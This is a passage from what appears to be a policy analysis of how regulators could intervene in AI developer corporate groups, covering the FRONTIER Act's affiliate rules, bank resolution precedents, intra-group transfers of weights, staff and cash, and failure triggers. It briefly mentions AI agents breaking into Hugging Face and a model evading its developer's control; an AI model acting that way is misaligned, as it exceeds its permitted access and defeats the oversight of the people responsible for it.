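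The same rule could reach companies that rent out computers. SpaceX is not Anthropic's affiliate, but it supplies some of Anthropic's computing. If the Secretary suspended a Claude model and sent SpaceX a copy of the order, SpaceX would take a serious risk by knowingly keeping that model running. A cloud provider that couldn't see what its customers were running would have a better defence. A definition based on training leaves out the company that rents out the computers for a training run, and this rule would solve much of that problem.

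Successors are harder to bind with an order. In *Regal Knitwear Co. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1945), the Supreme Court accepted that a labour board's order could name successors and assigns, but held that whether it bound a particular buyer depended on the buyer's relationship with the seller. The FRONTIER Act's rule is firmer and would stop a developer from evading a suspension by selling the model to a friendly company that then switched it back on.

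This approach works less well if a developer sells its weights before the order is issued. A buyer that has trained no models is not a frontier developer, as under SB 53. The buyer might count as the seller's assign, but the Secretary must first find that the seller's own activity presents the risk, and the seller is no longer doing anything with the model. Defining "frontier developer" to include any company that acquires a frontier model's weights would close this gap.

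Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers two kinds of related model. The first is any version made by changing the suspended model's weights, for example by fine-tuning it, merging it with another model or storing its weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper machines. The second is any model developed after the order that learned in substantial part from the suspended model's outputs or weights. If the order didn't cover these later models, a group could use the suspended model to generate training data for a successor and release the successor under a new name.

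Binding the whole group adds little once a model's weights are public. An unrelated company could download and modify the weights without acting in concert with the developer. The order would cover the modified model, but the company running it would not have to obey.

### The definition of affiliate

Everything that depends on affiliates rests on the FRONTIER Act's short and awkward definition of the term. It covers an entity that "controls another entity through an intermediary", one that the other entity controls "through such intermediary", and one that is under common control with the other "through such intermediary". The definition leaves out direct control, which SB 53 covers along with control through intermediaries.

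| Relationship to the developer | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| Parent that owns the developer directly | Affiliate | Not an affiliate |
| Parent's own parent | Affiliate | Affiliate |
| Subsidiary that the developer owns directly | Affiliate | Not an affiliate |
| Subsidiary of that subsidiary | Affiliate | Affiliate |
| Sister company, where one parent owns both directly | Affiliate | Probably not an affiliate |

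On the literal reading, an order would bind companies connected to a developer through an intermediate company, but not its direct parent or subsidiaries. If Anthropic, PBC owns its Irish company directly, the Irish company would not be its affiliate. If OpenAI Group PBC directly owns the company that trains OpenAI's models, the OpenAI Foundation would be an affiliate of that company but the Group would not. A corporate group could also take a parent outside the definition by removing a holding company between the parent and the developer.

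A court might still apply the words as they stand. In *Lamie v. United States Trustee* (2004), the Supreme Court enforced a bankruptcy provision as written, even though Congress had apparently made a drafting mistake. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), it refused to assume that an environmental statute had made parent companies liable for their subsidiaries just because they controlled them. The bill's criminal penalties would give a defendant another argument, because courts resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

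There are also good arguments for a broader reading. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), the Supreme Court rejected the most natural grammatical reading of a criminal statute because it would have produced results Congress was unlikely to have wanted. It is hard to see why Congress would bind a grandparent company and exempt the parent in between. The bill has other signs of hasty drafting, such as numbering its definitions but referring to them elsewhere by letter. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the higher tiers as "measured with affiliates", without suggesting that this excludes the nearest ones.

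A court would probably count direct parents and subsidiaries as affiliates if the government sought an injunction to stop a dangerous activity, but it might hesitate to do so in a criminal trial. In many cases it could avoid the question, because a direct parent that knew of the order and helped the developer defy it would be acting in concert with the developer, whether or not it was an affiliate. But the revenue and spending tests have no similar rule to fall back on. In a group with only two companies, a literal reading could exclude all the parent's revenue and spending and put the developer in a lower tier.

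The bill also doesn't define control, so it leaves open who controls Anthropic and whether Microsoft is an affiliate of OpenAI. The simplest fix would be to copy SB 53's reference to direct control and add a definition of control like those in banking law.

Congress has time to make these repairs because the bill is still at an early stage. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties, and it went to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote in December was possible (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

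Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without her fellow sponsor Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers. Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would let states keep stricter laws, but she had not published the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. If Congress has not passed the bill by then, it will lapse and a member will have to reintroduce it.

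### Single and multiple points of entry

Banking regulators have worked out in more detail where to act in a group. In a single point of entry strategy, the authorities take over only the parent and keep its subsidiaries running. The Bank of England and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, described this approach in a 2012 joint paper. In a multiple point of entry strategy, authorities take over different parts of the group separately, often in different countries.

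Suppose a parent owns one bank. The bank has $100 billion in assets and owes $80 billion to depositors and $12 billion to the parent, which leaves $8 billion of equity. The parent's only assets are that equity and its loan to the bank. It owes $14 billion to its own bondholders, which leaves it with $6 billion of equity. The bank then loses $10 billion.

| $ billion | Before the loss | After the loss | After the authorities act |
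|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's assets | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Bank's deposits | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Bank's debt to its parent | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Bank's equity | 8 | −2 | 10 |
| Parent's bonds | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Parent's equity | 6 | −4 | 10 |

The authorities cancel the bank's debt to its parent, which turns the bank's $2 billion shortfall into $10 billion of equity. They then take over the parent. Its shareholders lose their $6 billion, and its bondholders exchange $14 billion of claims for shares worth $10 billion. Investors in the parent absorb the whole $10 billion loss, while the bank stays open and its depositors lose nothing.

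This works only if the parent has sold enough long-term bonds and passed enough of the money to its subsidiaries as loans that the authorities can cancel. The subsidiaries' suppliers and trading partners must not be able to end their contracts when the parent fails. Foreign regulators must also trust the plan, because a regulator that fears for local depositors may seize the subsidiary in its own country first.

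A multiple point of entry strategy requires subsidiaries that can survive without one another. Santander, a Spanish bank with large businesses in Latin America, has planned for this strategy because its subsidiaries mostly raise their own money. Suppose a Mexican subsidiary has $50 billion in assets, funded by $40 billion in deposits, $6 billion in bonds held by outside investors and $4 billion in equity held by the Spanish parent. If the subsidiary loses $7 billion, the Mexican authorities can wipe out the parent's $4 billion and make the bondholders absorb the other $3 billion. The parent loses its investment but can keep operating, provided that it has not guaranteed the subsidiary's debts and doesn't depend on its computers or staff.

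European law also lets authorities act on one company because of trouble in another. Under the Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive, they can take over a holding company that does not meet the conditions for resolution if a subsidiary bank does, the bank's failure threatens the group, and action at the parent is necessary. This is probably the closest banking precedent for the combined answer. Authorities have little experience of using a single point of entry for a very large bank, though. The Swiss authorities had such a plan for Credit Suisse in March 2023, but they arranged a sale to UBS instead.

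A single point of entry would suit an AI developer's financial failure. If a parent ran out of money while its models were still safe, an authority could take over the parent, keep paying the people who guard the weights, and maintain service for hospitals. But the strategy relies on investors whose claims the authority can cut without stopping the business. An AI developer such as Anthropic may owe much more to the companies that supply its computers than to such investors. Those suppliers might switch off the machines if the authority cut their claims, unless the law required them to continue.

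The strategy of taking over the parent and keeping the subsidiary running does not suit a dangerous model. The authorities can move a bank's losses up to its parent by changing who owes what to whom, but nothing similar would make a model safer. If the model itself is the problem, the regulator may not want to keep the subsidiary running, and a FRONTIER-style order then fits better than a takeover of the parent.

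Multiple points of entry would require AI subsidiaries to be much more independent than they probably are. An Irish company that only resells access to a model whose weights are stored in Texas would have nothing to run if its American parent collapsed. A regulator could require it to keep its own copy of the weights, staff and computers, so that European hospitals could keep using the model. Such separation mostly costs banks money, but for an AI developer each extra copy of the weights would also give thieves another target.

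### Fairness, notice and customers

A group-wide order would place little burden on affiliates that had nothing to do with the danger, though binding them may seem unfair. Section 8 restricts activity involving a model and its descendants, so a rocket business in the same group as a chatbot developer could keep building and launching rockets, even if it came under a federal order because of a model it had never used. It would only have to avoid taking over or helping with the suspended work.

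The bill is also more lenient toward parent companies than European competition law, under which the Commission can fine a parent for its subsidiary's cartel. Under section 8, a bound company faces a penalty if it violates the order itself, but it isn't automatically liable for the developer's violation. This is fairer to the parent, but a training subsidiary with few assets might ignore an order knowing it could never pay the fine. The government would then have to rely more on the threat of prison for executives and its power to seek an injunction.

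The objection is stronger for an affiliate that uses the suspended model safely, such as a sister company that sorts customer complaints with it on computers with no connection to the outside world. The sister company might reasonably want an exemption, but only the developer can request a hearing or apply for the order to be lifted. The sister company would have to persuade the developer to argue on its behalf, or wait for a final order and try to challenge it in court. It could not wait to be sued and contest the order then, because the bill prevents a defendant in an enforcement case from disputing the validity of a final order.

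Supporters can point out that in an emergency the government often acts first and holds a hearing later. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal officials halt dangerous mining immediately, because the mine operator could get a prompt hearing afterwards. That reasoning supports a provisional order against the developer, but it gives less support to a procedure that makes an affiliate stop work and gives it no hearing of its own. Congress could let any company bound by the order apply for an exemption while the order stays in force. This would take some of the Secretary's time but would not let the danger continue.

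A related weakness is that an affiliate could break the order before hearing of it. An order takes effect when the Secretary serves it on the developer. The bill requires "actual notice" for outsiders who act in concert with the developer, but not for affiliates. Companies with a common owner may not share a headquarters or a legal department. If Elon Musk's control of two otherwise separate companies made them affiliates, an order against one would bind the other at once.

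The rule exists because, if every affiliate had to receive its own copy before the order bound it, a group with hundreds of companies could move the model to one that the Secretary had not yet found. The criminal penalty requires a wilful violation, which should protect an affiliate that did not know of the order. Each order must also include a timeline for compliance, so the Secretary could give affiliates a day to respond. A better rule would require every frontier developer to keep an up-to-date list of its affiliates and name one person to receive orders for all of them. An affiliate would then face civil penalties only after a short period, or as soon as it knew of the order.

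An order that binds the whole group could disrupt customers much more seriously than one that binds only the developer, because it stops an affiliate that might otherwise have kept a hospital's service running. Section 8 also does not require the Secretary to plan for customers who depend on the model, whereas a single point of entry strategy exists largely to keep essential services going.

The Secretary could reduce the harm by writing a narrow order. The bill allows restrictions on particular users, purposes or ways of reaching a model, and an order can depend on whether certain safeguards are in place. For example, the Secretary could stop a model from running code on the internet but let hospitals keep using it to summarise patients' notes. Customers could also often switch to an older model, because an order does not automatically cover the models that the suspended one descends from.

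A narrow order will not always be enough. If a model is evading its developer's control, the Secretary may not be able to tell which uses are safe, and switching to an older model may remove an ability that a hospital relies on. An authority could prepare by requiring developers to keep an earlier model ready and to test the switch with their most important customers. Earlier intervention would also help. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

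## How risk moves between companies in a group

Companies in the same group can transfer a model, the people who guard it or the money that pays those people within a day, usually without needing anyone's permission. Most transfers have ordinary business reasons. For example, a parent may collect spare cash from its subsidiaries, or a data-centre company may use the group's model to manage its cooling. But a transfer can also move a risk out of the company that a regulator is watching. AI regulators have hardly any experience of this yet, so most of the evidence comes from polluting factories, lawsuits over talcum powder, export controls and merger law.

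### Copies and successors of a model

Model weights are computer files. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a company can send from one data centre to another in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The training company keeps its original, so a regulator that inspected only that company might find its servers well guarded and never learn that a sister company has a second copy that hundreds of contractors can access.

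A company can also assign its weights, which means transferring its legal rights in them to another company. The files may stay on the same machines with the same people in charge, but the new owner can now decide whether to sell, publish or delete the model. If a training company assigned its model to a sister company abroad, it could answer an order to withdraw the model by saying that it no longer had the right to do so. The new owner might have no computers, so a regulator that watched only that company could miss the one that still holds the files.

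An affiliate may use the model internally through an account from the training company. The affiliate's software sends the model instructions and acts on the answers. The danger depends largely on what the model can reach, such as the affiliate's code or its power controls. The training company's logs would record the requests, but not necessarily what the affiliate's software did next. A regulator that watched the deploying company would miss this use because no customer is involved. The group's consolidated accounts would not reveal it either.

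Advance notice of internal use would help. In *The Frontier Scenario*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation uses a fictional story to show how its proposed rules would work. A developer in the story notifies the government 45 days before it uses a new model internally, and reports every quarter how much of its own research it has automated. The same company develops and uses the model, so a real law would have to extend the notice requirement to use by affiliates.

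Distillation, which means training a new model on an old model's answers, can be harder to trace than copying. A company sends the old model many questions, records the answers and trains the new model to reproduce them. The new model can pick up much of the old one's ability with far less computing, and it contains none of the original weights. A sister company would not need the fraudulent accounts that an outsider might use. In June 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of distilling Claude through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026).

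If a sister company distilled a model, a regulator overseeing the company that trained the original would see only heavy use by an internal customer. At the sister company, the regulator might see a training run well below 10^26 operations. SB 53 would probably treat the distilled model as new, so the count of operations would restart at zero. The FRONTIER Act would extend an order to distilled models, but only those developed after the order.

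### Staff, computing and licences

A group can lend staff without changing anyone's employer. Suppose a service company employs the engineers who watch for misuse of a model, and the parent reassigns them to a product launch. The service company's headcount stays the same, and the company that trains the model never had these engineers on its payroll. A regulator would notice the change only if it counted the people watching for misuse.

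Computing power can move in the same way. If a data-centre company takes 5,000 of the 6,000 chips that run safety monitoring and uses them to train a new model, the monitoring will fall behind. The data-centre company will be as busy and as well paid as before, so a regulator watching only that company would have no reason to worry.

A licence lets one company use another's model without owning it. Depending on the terms, the licensee may be able to remove filters, fine-tune the model or let others use it. A regulator that examined only the owner would have to read the licence to learn what the licensee can do, and companies in the same group may have no written licence.

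Large technology companies have gained much of what a takeover would give them by licensing a start-up's technology and hiring its staff. In March 2024 Microsoft licensed the technology of Inflection, a start-up with its own models and chatbot, and hired almost all its staff, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman. The deal was worth $650 million, billed as a licensing fee, according to CNA's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports*. That August, Google licensed the technology of Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, and hired its two founders and some of its researchers for a reported $2.7 billion.

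Both start-ups kept operating under their own names. A regulator watching only Inflection would have seen the same company with the same models, but with almost nobody left who had built them. Character.AI kept its users and said it would rely more on other companies' models. A trigger based on one company taking control of another might have missed both deals. Responsibility also became harder to assign. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using Character.AI heavily, sued both Character.AI and Google, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the claims against Google proceed.

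British merger law was flexible enough to apply to the Inflection deal despite its form. In *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, the UK Competition and Markets Authority treated the hiring and the licence together as a merger, but then cleared the deal because it saw no realistic threat to competition.

American authorities have moved more slowly. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that the agency was beginning to examine such deals. But he offered no single rule for when one becomes an acquisition that companies must report, according to Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026). CNA reported that no regulator had undone such a deal by then. In September the Justice Department was investigating whether the chip maker Nvidia had structured a deal with the start-up Groq to avoid review, according to Stanciuc's *The Justice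 Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (2026). Public estimates of that deal's value range from about $17 billion to $20 billion, according to Mogin Law's *Nvidia-Groq AI Deal*.

These authorities deal with competition, not safety, and the deals were between separate companies. The same transfer would be easier within a group, because the parent controls both sides and merger law generally doesn't cover reorganisations under one owner. An AI regulator would therefore need its own rule requiring companies to report large movements of staff. It might also have to track individuals. The founders and staff of spyware companies often reappear at new companies after the old ones attract scrutiny, and the Atlantic Council recommends tracking key people in AI for the same reason.

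### Ownership just below the threshold

A parent can take a unit out of its group without giving up all its influence. The parent sets up a new company, gives it a model and some staff, and sells enough of the shares to fall below whatever percentage the law uses to define control. It may keep the largest shareholding, a licence to the model and a contract to supply computing. A minority stake can bring a company more than shares. In 2025 Meta took 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took a senior role in Meta's superintelligence laboratory, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC To Reportedly Closely Review Big Tech Talent Deals From Startups*.

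If a parent spun out a unit this way, a regulator that monitored the group might stop monitoring the unit as soon as it was sold, and one that monitored only the new company could miss how much it still depended on its former parent.

The US Commerce Department has faced a similar problem in export controls. Its Bureau of Industry and Security keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, and exporters need a licence to supply them with controlled goods. The restrictions used to cover a listed company's branches but not its legally distinct subsidiaries, unless the Bureau listed those too. The Bureau explained in a rule in the Federal Register (2025) that listed companies could evade the restrictions by setting up new foreign companies, and that it had to keep publishing rules to add more names.

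The Bureau's solution was the Affiliates Rule, often called the 50% rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. It automatically extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least 50%, directly or indirectly. In an example from National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*, two listed companies with stakes of 30% and 20% together meet the threshold. The rule also applies down a chain of ownership, so if a listed company owns half of company B, and B owns half of company C, both B and C are covered. They would not be covered if the listed company owned only 49% of B and there were no other listed owners.

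The rule tests for ownership rather than control, so a listed company could choose the whole board of a foreign company and keep it outside the rule by holding only 40% of the shares. Under the Federal Register notice, shared directors and large minority stakes are a "red flag" that the exporter must investigate further. An ownership test would also miss the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power over Anthropic's board.

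The 50% rule applied for only six weeks, so there is little evidence of how well it works. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China, which suspended controls on its rare earth mineral exports in return. Under the Bureau's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025), the suspension was to end on 9 November 2026. The Bureau has since extended it through 10 January 2027 to match an extension of the truce, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The rule will then return unless the Bureau acts again. A similar rule in the Treasury's sanctions programmes remains in force.

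Even if the 50% rule returned, it might not stop Chinese groups from using American AI models through subsidiaries. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parents as having likely ties to China's military, but the rule does not apply to that list. The Atlantic Council wants to expand the rule and require companies that resell AI services to disclose their owners.

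The Bureau also chose not to apply the 50% rule to denial orders, which cut a company off from American exports. It already had a separate procedure for extending those orders to related companies, which get notice and a chance to respond. A similar procedure could give affiliates the hearing that the FRONTIER Act does not offer.

### Cash and liabilities

Parent companies often collect their subsidiaries' spare cash every night and lend it back when needed. A training company in such a group may have almost no money in the bank but still pay its bills on time. It may also be liable for another company's debts if it has guaranteed them, as AIG did for its Financial Products unit. A regulator that looked only at the training company's bank balance could mistake the nightly transfers for financial trouble or miss the risk from the guarantees.

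A corporate group can quickly move lawsuits from one company to another, as Johnson & Johnson did with its talc litigation. Its consumer subsidiary, which sold Band-Aids and Tylenol, faced more than 38,000 lawsuits alleging that its talcum powder had caused ovarian cancer, which the group denied. On 12 October 2021, the group used a Texas law that allows one company to divide into two. According to *In re LTL Management, LLC* (2023), a ruling by the Third Circuit federal appeals court, a new consumer company took the valuable brands, and a second company, LTL Management, took nearly all the talc liabilities, about $6 million in cash and a royalty business worth $367 million. LTL could also demand up to about $61.5 billion from Johnson & Johnson and the new consumer company to pay talc claims and its running costs.

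LTL filed for bankruptcy two days later, which automatically paused the lawsuits against it. Bankruptcy judges also halted talc claims against Johnson & Johnson and hundreds of other parties that were not bankrupt. A regulator watching only the new consumer company would have seen it shed tens of thousands of lawsuits at once. If the regulator had also examined LTL, it would have found a company whose staff all worked for Johnson & Johnson and whose ability to pay depended on a contract with its parents.

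The Third Circuit ordered the case dismissed in January 2023 because LTL was not in financial distress. The lower court had considered the old consumer company's troubles, but the appeals judges assessed LTL's finances separately from any other company's. That assessment still had to include LTL's right to $61.5 billion in funding, which the judges called "an ATM disguised as a contract". The funding was meant to protect claimants, but it left LTL too financially sound to qualify for bankruptcy.

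Johnson & Johnson's companies then terminated the first funding agreement, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery values the replacement at about $30 billion. LTL filed again in April 2023, hours after the first case formally ended. A judge dismissed the second case in July because LTL was still not in financial distress, according to Axios' *Federal judge rejects Johnson & Johnson's second talc bankruptcy filing* (2023).

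A third attempt, through another new subsidiary, failed in March 2025. The judge objected to irregularities in the claimants' vote and to a plan that would have shielded more than 700 other parties, according to Cadwalader's *Johnson & Johnson’s “Red River” Bankruptcy Strategy Sinks on Third-Party Release Issues* (2025). In July 2026 Johnson & Johnson proposed to settle the remaining ovarian cancer lawsuits for $5.5 billion, according to ABC News' *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement* (2026).

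The bankruptcies failed, but the Third Circuit accepted that the division had moved the talc liabilities to LTL. An AI developer could use the same Texas law to put the lawsuits over an incident in one company and the model weights in another. The two funding agreements show that a promise between affiliates can be weak protection, because the same parent ultimately controls both sides. An AI regulator that took a parent's promise of support into account would need the power to stop the group from cancelling it.

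### Liability and spending on prevention

Protecting a parent from its subsidiary's liabilities can also reduce what the group spends on preventing harm. Akey and Appel (2021) tested this with industrial pollution in *The Limits of Limited Liability*. They used the Supreme Court's 1998 *Bestfoods* ruling, which protected some parents from the cost of cleaning up their subsidiaries' toxic sites. Before the ruling, some federal appeals courts had held parents liable if they controlled a subsidiary or were able to control it. Courts in other regions already used a narrower test, so the ruling changed much less there.

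Akey and Appel used a method called difference-in-differences to compare how emissions changed at subsidiaries' plants in the two kinds of area. For example, if waste rose from 100 tons to 104 at plants in the newly protected areas and fell from 100 to 97 at plants elsewhere, the estimated effect of the ruling would be an increase of 7 tons. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 subsidiary plants each.

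In the five years after the ruling, toxic releases to the ground, such as waste in landfills, rose by about 5–9% at the newly protected plants relative to the others. These plants also cut pollution-preventing changes to production, such as modifying equipment, by 15–17%. Output and employment hardly changed, so the extra pollution probably came from weaker prevention rather than higher output. The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries less able to pay their debts. Subsidiaries whose parents were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities accounted for much of it.

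The last result is the most relevant to AI. A developer short of money has a similar reason to cut security and monitoring if others will bear most of the losses from an accident. A regulator watching only the parent would see the parent's finances improve and miss the growing danger at the subsidiary.

The size of the effect does not carry over to AI, because the estimate comes from one change in American environmental law. The method also assumes that plants in both kinds of area would have followed similar trends without the ruling. It compares plants with the same parent, so a parent that moved polluting work from one area to another could raise the estimate without adding to total pollution. Output did not change, which makes this less likely. The study does not measure how often companies put hazardous work into subsidiaries.

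Among major chemical companies, each added layer of subsidiaries was associated with 39% higher toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. The layers may not have caused the pollution. Companies with dirtier plants may add more layers because they expect more lawsuits.

### Limits on a bank's dealings with affiliates

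American banking law restricts transfers within a group before anything goes wrong. Section 23A of the Federal Reserve Act, which dates from 1933, limits a bank's loans to its affiliates, its guarantees for them and its purchases of their assets. The total may not exceed 10% of the bank's capital and surplus for any one affiliate, or 20% for all of them together. A bank with $10 billion of capital and surplus could therefore lend its parent at most $1 billion, and if it did, it could lend its sister companies only another $1 billion in total. Each loan needs collateral worth at least 100% of its value, rising to 130% for riskier kinds of collateral.

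Section 23B, which Congress added in 1987, requires a bank to deal with affiliates on terms at least as good for the bank as those it would get from unrelated companies. It covers services as well as loans, so a parent cannot take money out of a bank by having it overpay a sister company for computing.

Both rules have gaps. Section 23A does not cover dividends, which have separate limits. The Federal Reserve can also grant exemptions, and it faces the most pressure to do so in a crisis. In August 2007, as credit became hard to get, the Federal Reserve let Citibank and Bank of America each lend up to $25 billion through affiliated securities firms. Congress made exemptions harder to obtain in 2010.

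An AI law could set similar limits for cash, staff and computing, because a training company has less of each once it hands some over. For example, the law could require a regulator's consent before a training company lent out more than 10% of its security staff. But percentage limits make little sense for weights, since the training company still has its own copy after sharing them. Requiring a market price would not help much either, because a sister company could pay that price for a copy and still store it insecurely. A better rule for weights would require notice before each transfer and require the recipient to meet the training company's security standard.

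### One group and five moves

A hypothetical group, Merrow Holdings and its three wholly owned subsidiaries, shows how these channels affect the four approaches to intervention. The figures cover one year and exclude payments within the group.

| Company | What it does | Revenue | Spending on AI | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrow Labs | Trains Model A | $50 million | $1.1 billion | 2 × 10^26 operations |
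| Merrow Cloud | Runs the data centres | $150 million | $300 million | None |
| Merrow Apps | Sells a chatbot based on Model A | $600 million | $200 million | None |
| Whole group | | $800 million | $1.6 billion | 2 × 10^26 operations |

Suppose each approach uses a simple rule, adapted from the laws and proposals already described:

- **Group:** the law covers majority-owned companies that together spend more than $1 billion on AI, and the regulator judges them by group-wide accounts and staffing but can inspect any of them.
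- **Training company:** the law covers a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and has more than $500 million in revenue, counting affiliates.
- **Deploying company:** the law covers a company that offers AI to others and, with its affiliates, earns at least $500 million from it.
- **Combined:** the regulator looks for trouble in the training company, and its order then binds majority-owned affiliates, anyone who acquires the model from them, and models distilled after the order.

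"Trouble" means weak security or too little money to maintain it. All four rules cover Merrow at the start, and the group then makes five moves, one after another.

Merrow Labs gives Merrow Cloud a copy of Model A's weights to help run the data centres, and Cloud keeps it on a poorly protected server. None of the figures change. A group regulator could find the server by inspecting Cloud, but a regulator watching Labs or Apps would find nothing wrong there. Under the combined rule, an order could bind Cloud, but only after the regulator found trouble at Labs. The regulator might argue that Labs failed on security by giving a copy to a careless sister company.

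Cloud distills Model A into a new model, Model B, by training it on Model A's answers, using 3 × 10^25 operations. At the chip price assumed earlier, this costs about $42 million and brings the group's spending to $1.642 billion. Model B is almost as good as Model A at breaking into computers. Cloud has not crossed the training threshold and does not sell Model B, so only the group rule covers it. The combined rule would cover it only if Model A had already been under an order.

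Labs lends 45 of its 60 security engineers to Apps, which had 20. Labs is left with 15 and Apps has 65, but the group total is still 80. A regulator that judged Merrow by its total staff would see no change, and one that watched Apps would see an improvement. A regulator watching Labs would see that three-quarters of its team had gone and, under the combined rule, could also order Apps to send the engineers back.

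**Spinning out the new model.** Merrow moves Model B and its researchers to a new company, Tern, keeps 49% of the shares and sells the rest to investors. In its first year Tern spends $350 million on AI and earns $250 million from selling access to Model B. The group rule still covers Merrow, which spends more than $1 billion, but it no longer covers Model B. Tern is also too small for the US-style training and deployment rules. The EU AI Act would cover Tern if it sold Model B in Europe, because the Act has no revenue threshold for model providers.

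**Moving cash and lawsuits.** Labs has $700 million in cash. The parent takes $600 million of it as a dividend and makes Labs responsible for $900 million of claims over the chatbot that Apps sells. Labs's remaining cash covers less than five weeks of spending. The group's total cash and liabilities have not changed, and Apps looks healthier. Only a regulator that examined Labs separately would see the problem.

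| Move | Group | Training company | Deploying company | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Yes | No | No | Only after a finding against Labs |
| Distilling Model B | Yes | No | No | Only if Model A was already under an order |
| Lending the engineers | Only if the regulator looks at separate teams | Yes | No | Yes |
| Spinning out Tern | No | No | Not under the US-style rule, but yes under the EU AI Act | Only if Model A was already under an order |
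| Moving cash and lawsuits | Only if the regulator looks at separate accounts | Yes | No | Yes |

The group rule and the training-company rule mostly fail in different cases. The group rule works well when a model spreads to another company in the group, and the training-company rule works well when the parent takes resources away from Labs. A regulator that used both would miss only Tern. The combined rule could do almost as well as using both if it let the regulator act on trouble at any company in the group that held Model A or a model distilled from it, not only Labs.

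Tern is harder to deal with because it may really be independent. Under banking law's 25% test of control, Tern would still be Merrow's affiliate if the 49% stake carried ordinary votes. If Merrow cut its stake to 20% but Tern still bought $120 million of its computing from Merrow Cloud, about a third of Tern's spending, the Federal Reserve would still presume control under its test of business ties. That presumption would no longer apply if Merrow held less than 5% of the votes. The regulator would then need a separate basis for covering Tern, such as a power to designate a developer based on what its model can do.

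## What should count as failure or likely failure

In the Merrow example, a company was in trouble if its security was weak or it had too little money to maintain that security. A law would have to define financial failure and safety failure separately. A company fails financially when it can't pay its debts as they fall due, or when it owes more than its assets are worth. It fails on safety when it can no longer keep the risk from its models at an acceptable level, for example because it can't contain them during tests, protect their weights or notice when someone misuses them.

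Financial failure and safety failure can happen separately. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was short of money when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A bankrupt developer might do little harm if it had already switched off its models and secured the weights.

Acceptable risk is harder to define than insolvency. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act, safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a developer expects $50 billion of benefits from a model that has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million, so the model passes. If half the monitoring staff then leave and the chance rises to 10%, the expected damage is $2 billion. The model still passes, although the risk of that damage is ten times as high. To detect that change, a trigger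 for intervention would need either a fixed limit on risk or a comparison with the developer's earlier condition.

### How a shortage of money becomes a safety problem

Akey and Appel's study of pollution suggests that a company short of money may cut security and monitoring, which bring in no revenue. Suppose a training company has $600 million in cash and spends $100 million a month, including $8 million on security and monitoring. It will run out of money in six months. Cutting the $8 million to $2 million would keep it going for only about 12 more days. A reserve that paid for a full year of security and monitoring at the original level would cost $96 million, less than the company spends in a month. So a regulator could protect this work cheaply if it acted while the company still had the money.

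Safeguards can also fail without any decision to cut them. Security engineers may leave when their shares lose value. A cloud supplier that hasn't been paid may switch off the computers that run the monitoring. Managers who need revenue quickly may release a model before the safety team has finished testing it. Conversely, a serious incident may bring lawsuits and drive away customers until the company can't pay its bills.

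### The banking triggers

Under the European Union's 2014 directive, authorities can find a bank "failing or likely to fail" on any of four grounds:

- It breaches the conditions of its licence, or soon will, seriously enough to justify withdrawing the licence. Losses that consume all or much of its capital are one example.
- Its assets are worth less than its liabilities, or soon will be.
- It can't pay its debts as they fall due, or soon won't be able to.
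- It needs extraordinary public financial support, with exceptions for some kinds of support to solvent banks.

Authorities need objective evidence for any prediction about the near future. Before they can take over a bank that is failing or likely to fail, they must also conclude that no private rescue or supervisory measure would prevent the failure in a reasonable time, and that resolution is necessary in the public interest.

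As enacted in 2014, the directive also let supervisors intervene earlier, by imposing corrective measures once a bank breached the main prudential rules or was likely to do so in the near future, for instance because its liquidity was deteriorating rapidly. It suggested a warning level 1.5 percentage points above the bank's capital requirement. A bank required to hold 10% capital could face early intervention at 11.5%, while it still met the requirement.

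These grounds include governance problems as well as financial ones. The European Banking Authority's 2015 guidelines allow a finding of likely failure to rest partly on a prolonged deadlock in a bank's board or an accumulation of serious weaknesses in its governance. This is a useful precedent for AI because it allows that an organisation can fail by losing the ability to govern itself, even while it still has money.

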